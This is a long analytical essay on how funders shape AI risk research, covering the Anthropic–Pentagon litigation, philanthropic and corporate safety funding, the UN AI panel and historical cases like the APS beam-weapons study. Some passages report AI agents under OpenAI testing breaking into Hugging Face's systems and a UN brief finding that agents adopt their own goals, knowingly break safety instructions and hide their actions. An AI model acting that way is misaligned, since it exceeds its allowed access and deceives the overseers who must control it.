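The early rulings split. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures while the case continued, because she concluded they were probably unlawful retaliation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that on April 8 three judges in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

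The final rulings also conflicted. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. A top Pentagon official then reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*), though the administration was not entirely united on it. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defense procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
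| Measures under review | The president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a system, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

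The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures under different laws. A judge could consistently believe that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier who refuses its terms and that it may not forbid thousands of other companies to trade with that supplier. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from largely the same events.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority at length. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for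 limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only when the company turned down the term. The judges did not defend Hegseth's language about "virtue-signaling," but they noted that his post was squarely about the refusal.

Lin instead began with Anthropic's restrictions, which had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The private negotiations had stayed respectful, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press. Officials announced the penalties on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before making the findings the law requires. To her this looked like an attempt to make a public example of a critic.

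Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing cannot show which one led to the designation. Michael's memo of March 2, the only analysis behind the designation, does not separate them either. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and also that the company was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government's lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly, but she did not think they had proved it.

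The judges also differed over how real the danger was. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority pointed out that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement about a military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

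Lin gave little weight to what appear to be the same incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. It argued instead that a new version might contain changes that testers would miss.

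Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains her reasoning. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. She believed the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide whether it was also retaliation for speech, which was Lin's account of the motive.

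On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, calling the security rationale a pretext and the designation a warning to other companies (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems.

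### Punishing speech and choosing a supplier

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose what it buys, but they disagreed about whether it had done more than that. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and her order did not require it to keep using Claude. The majority in Washington held that the First Amendment does not oblige the Pentagon to stay in a contract it considers dangerous.

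One way to tell whether a sponsor is punishing a warning is to ask whether it would have treated a silent supplier the same way. A buyer that needs a product for autonomous weapons has a reason to drop any company that forbids that use, whether or not its chief executive has published warnings. This reason explains the exclusion of Claude from military systems fairly well. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from those systems, because other contractors had built it into products they sold to the Pentagon.

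The wider measures are much harder to explain as purchasing decisions. A company that makes boots for the Army and uses Claude to answer its customers' emails poses no obvious threat to a weapons system, yet Hegseth told such companies in his post to stop dealing with Anthropic. The president's order covered agencies with no role in national security. A buyer also has no need to warn companies it isn't buying from. But when the government's lawyer argued at a hearing in California that the government had acted as a contractor, the judge replied that officials were publicly calling the measures a warning to others, according to notes published by Lawfare.

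On this evidence, the Pentagon probably would have dropped Anthropic for refusing the term alone, but without the public quarrel it probably would not have gone as far beyond that as it did. This judgment concerns the Pentagon's motive and does not predict how the courts will finally rule.

The legal distinction matters less for the supply of warnings than it does for Anthropic. Even if the majority is entirely right and the Pentagon only exercised a buyer's choice, the contracts still go to companies that accept "all lawful uses" rather than to those that object to some. Over time the Pentagon's suppliers will include fewer people who raise such objections. This selection effect doesn't require hostility toward anyone. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which could mean that they didn't share them or that they kept quiet about them.

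### What the case shows about researchers

Anthropic's experience is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a professor or an engineer, because the company has expensive lawyers and many other customers. It estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and it fought them in two courts at once. Tamplin had no comparable way to resist when he lost his staff.

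The dispute also gave Anthropic's warning far more publicity than a quiet agreement would have. The government argued in California that the company "continues to speak freely" and that its value had risen. Lin answered that this showed only what happened while her March order was blocking the penalties. Both points are reasonable, but neither is much evidence of how the dispute affected people who had not yet spoken.

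The best evidence about researchers comes from AI company employees. In California, 38 people who worked at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could fail catastrophically. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on March 13, two weeks after Hegseth's announcement. Both companies sell AI to the Pentagon, and OpenAI had just accepted the kind of deal Anthropic had refused.

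These researchers quickly and publicly warned about silence in their field, against the government's position and on behalf of a competitor. Their warning is evidence that a threat from the Pentagon is not enough to stop all AI researchers from talking.

But the people who sign a brief are the ones least likely to be afraid. They filed it as a group, in their personal capacities, when many former officials and civil liberties groups were taking the same side. Their companies employ many thousands of people, and we can't tell from the brief why the rest did not sign. Most may never have heard of it, or may have agreed with the Pentagon. The signers were also defending a company's right to set limits, which is safer than saying their own employer is building something dangerous.

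Lin's ruling does not settle this question either. The legal test is whether the government's actions would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, so Anthropic did not have to produce anyone who had kept quiet. The government did not contest the point. The finding is sufficient in law, but as evidence about researchers it is a reasonable prediction that nobody has checked.

### What evidence of silence would look like

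Researchers who withhold warnings leave few records, but comparing drafts with finished papers should reveal some omissions. If researchers at companies with Pentagon contracts began to remove passages on surveillance or autonomous weapons after February 2026, earlier versions and internal review comments would show it. The reactor hearings were so revealing because they made documents of this kind public. AI companies could release similar documents voluntarily or under subpoena.

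Researchers could also count how often employees of the Pentagon's AI suppliers discussed military uses in papers, talks and signed letters in the year before the designation and the year after. They could compare the change with that among AI researchers whose employers do no military business. If both groups talked less, the subject may have dropped out of the news. A fall only among the suppliers' employees would suggest fear, or at least new instructions from management. It would help to know whether the same people kept raising their concerns in private.

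Surveys could reach people who left no drafts, but those who hide their views from a sponsor may hide them from a pollster too. A list experiment gets around part of this problem. The pollster randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year." The other sees the same four plus "I have left a concern about military use out of my work because of a sponsor." People in both groups report only how many statements are true for them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second averages 2.1, about 20% of the second group have left out such a concern because of a sponsor.

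This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the true share in the example could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. A survey large enough to compare junior with senior researchers, or suppliers' employees with everyone else, would need several thousand people. Nobody seems to have run a survey of this kind on military sponsors and AI.

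## Does company or philanthropic money remove the filter?

A researcher who gives up Pentagon money usually has to find another sponsor. The alternatives that Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend (civilian agencies, foundations and companies) also have interests, so changing sponsors may only change which risks are easy to raise.

### What company researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what companies and universities publish about AI risk. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They split the credit for joint papers, so OpenAI got half a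 paper if two of the four authors worked there. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 of the 9,439 papers and the companies 1,527.

The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for the universities. But company researchers concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), and had largely left the study of bias to academics.

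Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once people are using AI products. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. The rates below are their counts divided by each group's total.

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
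| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies published much less on medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much on factual and coding errors. Customers notice when a chatbot gets facts wrong, so a company has the same kind of reason to study errors as the Pentagon has to study fragile software. A company can more easily ignore harm to people who aren't its customers, such as the readers of convincing propaganda.

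The comparison is rough. The companies' figure for medicine rests on nine papers and their figure for misinformation on eight, and a paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "hospital" or "clinician." The universities also have sponsors, and one of the six, Carnegie Mellon, depends heavily on the Pentagon. Company money cannot explain every gap either, since neither the companies nor the universities published anything on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, even though Character.AI already faced lawsuits over teenagers who had harmed themselves.

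Academics may avoid some of these subjects because they cannot get the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products, and pay for much of the research. Few other industries that might face regulation have both advantages. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier needs conversation records that only the company has.

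Papers also cover only the research that companies chose to publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies' published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work from competitors. Company researchers could have studied misinformation at length without outsiders knowing.

Companies also fund research outside their own laboratories. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from 10 leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers were cited more often and increasingly cited one another. A company's priorities could spread this way to researchers it has never paid, much as newcomers copied productive scientists in Holman and Bruner's model. But companies may also choose researchers who were already doing influential work.

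In a neighboring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 20% of papers, counting only ties mentioned in the papers themselves. The true share is higher because some authors did not mention their ties. Papers with ties drew about twice as much attention online as independent ones.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared this kind of funding with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies had paid for academic research partly to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The Abdallas argued that technology companies use similar methods to appear responsible, influence what academics study and find sympathetic experts. They found that most of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies.

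The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies hid strong evidence that their main product killed people, while technology companies fund a lot of ordinary computer science unrelated to harm. The Abdallas' figures show how many professors had a possible conflict of interest, but not how many changed their research because of it.

### What companies let their researchers publish

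The best-known dispute over publication began at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's team on AI ethics, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and the danger that people will mistake fluent writing for understanding. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions.

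Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of Google employees and other researchers signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review and apologized for how the episode had made some employees doubt their place at the company.

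Google tried to block a completed paper, or at least to remove the company's name from it, which is suppression even if Dean's criticisms were fair. Reviewers who only wanted a better paper could have asked for changes. That December, Reuters reported that Google had added a special review for papers on sensitive topics and had told some authors to "strike a positive tone." The attempt failed. The paper appeared in March 2021 and became one of the most cited critiques of language models. As in Astin's case, an open confrontation gave other people something to protest.

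In late 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

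OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. His position has merit, because a company that announces a problem it is helping to cause will face demands to do something about it. But a researcher who found evidence of job losses but no solution would have trouble publishing under that standard.

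Job losses are a use risk, since AI that does a person's work well is doing what its owner wants. OpenAI's customers and regulators also care about this risk. The accounts of this dispute rely heavily on WIRED's unnamed sources and identify no particular paper that OpenAI stopped, so they are better evidence of self-censorship, or of a change in the agenda, than of suppression.

Fortune (2024) had already reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months, and that the company was disbanding the team that studied whether the world was ready for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. Staff who leave can criticize OpenAI more freely, but they lose access to its data and unreleased models, and the company loses internal advisers.

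### Who pays for AI safety research

Many people who leave a company's safety team, or never want to join one, work for nonprofits that depend on donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list for people seeking grants, gives figures for the main donors. Many of these figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because donors give to each other.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected in 2026, $ million | Share |
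|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Others | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |

These totals exclude government spending and companies' spending on their own safety teams. Within philanthropy, though, AI safety researchers depend more on Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) than university computer scientists depend on the Pentagon.

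Coefficient's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They also own part of Anthropic. In 2025 they moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, about 79% of the money in the table came through funders whose main donors had a stake in Anthropic.

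Open Philanthropy has also had personal and financial ties to AI companies. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has written openly about the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit.

The dependence on AI companies' success is likely to grow. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes safety organizations that hope for donations from these employees but remember the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX failed in 2022, grantees of its founder's charity worried that they would have to return their grants. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and has formal authority over it. More than 60 organizations have joined a coalition to press for the foundation's assets to serve the public, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

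In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts software and AI models for developers. One of the outside groups OpenAI asked to analyze the break-in was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI systems is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." If the next wave of grants depends on the share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI, a finding that frightens investors could reduce funding for further research.

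Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation." He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. No one appears to have shown that Coefficient punished a grantee for criticizing Anthropic. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach is weak evidence that it is free to criticize Anthropic, because that work examined Anthropic's main rival at the rival's invitation.

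Tallinn's record is harder to explain by financial interest. His grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. A donor with a stake in a company may still put his convictions ahead of the investment. But the researchers he funds then depend on those convictions, and someone who came to think off-switches were unnecessary might have to look for another donor.

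### Loss of control and present harms

Critics think the donors' convictions have distorted the whole debate. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, had cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. By her count, these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, most of it from Open Philanthropy, which disputed the criticism.

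Sacks believes the donors make people too afraid of AI, while other critics believe they make people afraid of the wrong things. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI companies benefited when politicians worried about extinction, which is easier to relate to than statistical bias. In this version of the tobacco comparison, companies encourage a distant fear to avoid rules on what their products already do. Strauss and colleagues also attribute part of the gap in company research to an "x-risk" ideology that treats the model itself, rather than the business that deploys it, as the source of danger.

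The donors' effect on who works in the field is fairly well established. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This is the same kind of selection effect that Pentagon money may produce, but it favors a different risk.

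Donors defend their role by saying that someone had to fund a subject other sponsors ignored. Berger said that when his organization took up AI safety about 10 years ago, people found it "really weird." The argument for funding it was that the danger was unlikely but would matter enormously if it came. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both majority support among voters and a market. He also thinks recent events have made the early grants look prescient.

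The Hugging Face breach supports him on one point, because AI agents did serious things their developers had not wanted. The Pentagon funding calls that Widder and colleagues discuss contained nothing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, so researchers who wanted to study them had reason to welcome another sponsor. But donors could be right about a neglected danger and still have divided their money badly among the different dangers.

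The main disagreement is whether the money added research on loss of control or replaced research on present harms. If a donor pays for a fellowship that nobody else would have offered, the field gains a researcher at no loss to other work, unless the fellow would otherwise have studied a present harm such as biased hiring software. Settling the question would require tracking what applicants did after donors turned them down.

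At the sums expected for 2026, some replacement seems likely. The table's total of almost $1.8 billion is about two-thirds of what the US government spent on all university computer science in fiscal year 2024, though much of the donors' money goes to policy work and training. Research on present harms also has donors, such as the Omidyar Network, which helped fund Strauss and colleagues, but nothing in the evidence here suggests they spend as much.

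Coefficient may strengthen its influence by finding most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that they closed one open call for proposals to make time to develop strategy and look for people to carry it out. ARPA's managers worked in much the same way in the 1960s, with the same advantages and dangers. Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, that other donors could correct its blind spots, and that many of its main grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere.

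### The UN's scientific panel

The same argument came up at the United Nations in 2026. In February, the General Assembly appointed 40 scientists and other experts to a panel it had created to assess AI. The members include a director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the panel's two chairs. He also helps lead LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit whose first donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

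The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it did not include declarations of its members' interests. They also thought the panel had put catastrophic risk first without explaining why, an emphasis that matched the research of some prominent members. They stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel had defined AI in a way that left out the people who build it.

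On September 21 the UN Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Four days later, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

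The UN's *FAQ* on its AI panel says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that UN officials do not review or approve the findings. But disclosure to the UN doesn't let the public judge the conflicts. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments set up the panel without agreeing on how it would make its rules. For the UN's climate panel, governments had given member states the job of setting the conflict-of-interest policy.

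The ties do not seem to have made the panel go easy on OpenAI. A donor hoping to protect an investment in AI would probably not have wanted the announcement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The brief is more consistent with the accusation that donors favor work on loss-of-control risk. But the panel was responding to a real and alarming breach, and a panel without ties to these donors might well have chosen the same subject.

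Governments limited the panel more clearly than any donor did. Its mandate covers only the "non-military domain," so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or military surveillance, even if its members are worried about them. This is an agenda effect, and it excludes the use risks that critics of Pentagon funding care about most.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian government funders have no product to sell or investment to protect, but they answer to politicians. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. Critics were already worried about who would influence the British one. Byline Times (2023) investigated its predecessor, a government task force, and warned of undue influence from private interests. It also noted that some task force members were effective altruists.

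In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study loss of control, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

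The American institute changed more. In March 2025 its outside research partners received new terms that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias." In June the secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that the new center would not limit innovators. The center would still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assess foreign AI systems.

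As with the Mansfield Amendment, the same institutions continued under new terms, which changed what their researchers could easily study. Neither government had to block a finding. Both countries dropped bias as a priority within months, though the evidence about it had not changed.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began canceling existing grants that no longer fit its priorities, including many on misinformation. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. Company researchers also covered misinformation less than most subjects, so a researcher who studied it in 2025 could have found both the foundation and companies reluctant to fund the work, for different reasons.

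Civilian agencies can also lose researchers without anyone redirecting them. Berger said the government institutes have had trouble hiring and keeping staff. AI companies compete for the same people and can pay far more.

### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better measurements of what a sponsor's money does. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that combines medical studies, brought together comparisons of company-funded and independent trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials.

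The review's results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that company-funded and independent trials were equally likely to favor the sponsor's product.

| Outcome in company-funded trials | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Product appears effective | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusion favors the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Findings on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

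If 50 of every 100 independent trials found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-funded trials did. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* gives a similar ratio of 1.32 for the 2012 version of the review. The estimate for harms, the result most relevant to missing warnings, is too imprecise to show whether company money makes a difference.

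Company-funded trials did about as well as independent ones on most standard checks for bias. But a company can follow every rule and still get a favorable result by testing its drug against a weak alternative or measuring a convenient outcome. The 2012 review also found signs that some authors drew conclusions their data did not justify.

The effect of company funding varies across medicine. Of 11 studies of funding and results in surgery, five found that company-funded research was more favorable and six did not. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked only at trials with some company funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by companies alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. Shared funding may reduce the effect, but the difference may also arise because companies fund the most promising drugs by themselves.

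These ratios should not be applied to AI. A drug trial tests whether one product works, and its authors usually declare who paid. Most of the evidence about AI concerns which subjects researchers choose, so there are no favorable results to count. Many AI papers also do not list their funders, and a professor with a company grant may be studying something the company does not sell. Even within medicine, *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about funding's effect on basic research.

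The closest match in AI to a sponsored drug trial is a company's safety test of its own model. In both, the sponsor profits if the product passes and can choose the test. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN panel for warning about such self-assessment and then relying on developers' evidence for its own claims. To calculate ratios like Cochrane's, researchers would need many cases in which a developer and an independent group tested the same model for the same danger.

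Research on animals suggests that sponsors may sometimes prefer caution. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found smaller benefits in the company-funded ones. A likely reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials loses money if early results are too optimistic. Favorable conclusions were still more common in the company-funded studies (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance. An AI company deciding whether a model is ready to sell, or an army deciding whether to rely on one, has a similar reason to want accurate tests, but less reason to publish them.

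## Which institutional designs have protected dissent?

Every sponsor has interests, so some institutions have tried to protect dissent with rules that limit what a sponsor can control. A researcher with an unwelcome warning needs freedom to choose the question, access to the facts, freedom to publish, and some protection afterwards. The researcher's organization needs that protection too. JASON's members see secret data and have university jobs to return to, but their clients choose the questions and own the reports. Other designs have different gaps, and events have tested several of them.

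### The beam weapons study

In November 1983, eight months after Reagan proposed his missile shield, the council of the American Physical Society (APS) authorized a study of beam weapons, which would destroy missiles in flight with lasers or streams of particles. The council hoped the study group would see classified information, according to *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

The society chose the subject itself and sought funding from two private foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. Physics Today published excerpts from the grant proposals. Both foundations also supported work on arms control, so they were not neutral in every respect, but neither sold weapons or held Pentagon contracts.

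The group had 17 members. Its leaders were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members worked at the Sandia weapons laboratory, an Air Force laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the study had plenty of inside knowledge despite its outside funding.

The government gave the group classified briefings on the condition that Pentagon reviewers clear its text. APS had told the group from the start to write an unclassified report, according to The Scientist's *APS*. The main findings survived a security review that took months. In April 1987 the group reported that beam weapons would have to improve by factors of 100 to more than a million to perform acceptably. Even in the best case, an informed decision about whether they could work would require "a decade or more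 of intensive research."

Supporters of missile defense quickly attacked the study. The day after its release, Holmes (1987) wrote in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the study "casts doubt on itself," and objected that it drew conclusions about the whole program from beam weapons alone. He had a point, because the missile defense office had changed its short-term plans during the study and now wanted to start with interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them.

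Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, went further in *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*, claiming that the group had made errors of up to a factor of 100 and that these always made defense look harder than it was. A packet from SDIO, the missile defense office, identifies him as chairman of the program's science advisory committee. The packet also lists statements that he and two weapons scientists, Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, made to House Republicans that May.

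In *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, Park replied on the physicists' behalf that only Wood and Canavan had challenged the study on technical grounds, and that the groups promoting missile defense were trying to discredit it. Los Alamos published Canavan's 70-page critique. In November, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* over whether the study group had been too pessimistic. Later events suggest it had not. In 2010 an Air Force laser carried by a Boeing 747 destroyed a test missile, but the Pentagon soon canceled the program because the laser was too expensive and its range too short.

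The APS council had made itself easier to criticize by issuing its own statement, which urged the government not to commit early to deploying any part of the shield. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, observed that people inevitably saw every action connected with the report as political. Still, the missile defense office could only argue, because it had no grant to cancel and no authority over the society. It wrote that it welcomed "informed, vigorous debate."

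### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. Congressional committees asked for studies. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office, and the Pentagon had no say in its budget.

In April 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a paper on beam weapons by Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist who later became secretary of defense. Carter, who had seen the relevant classified studies, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defense was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation." The head of the missile defense program, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, said the paper contained technical errors and wanted OTA to withdraw it. OTA had outside experts consider his objections and kept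 the paper in circulation.

OTA kept criticizing the program. In a 1988 report, it warned of a significant chance that the shield's software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, which was close to what Parnas had said when he resigned. The Pentagon had more success in limiting this report. The two sides could not agree on what was secret, and OTA published it without several chapters on whether the shield would survive an attack.

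Congress, which sponsored OTA, closed it in 1995 by ending its funding of about $22 million a year. Republicans had won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's spending, and critics in Congress said that OTA's studies took too long and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also remembered the missile defense papers. But the first of those papers was 11 years old, and OTA had since annoyed people on many other subjects, so the closure is poor evidence of retaliation for that warning.

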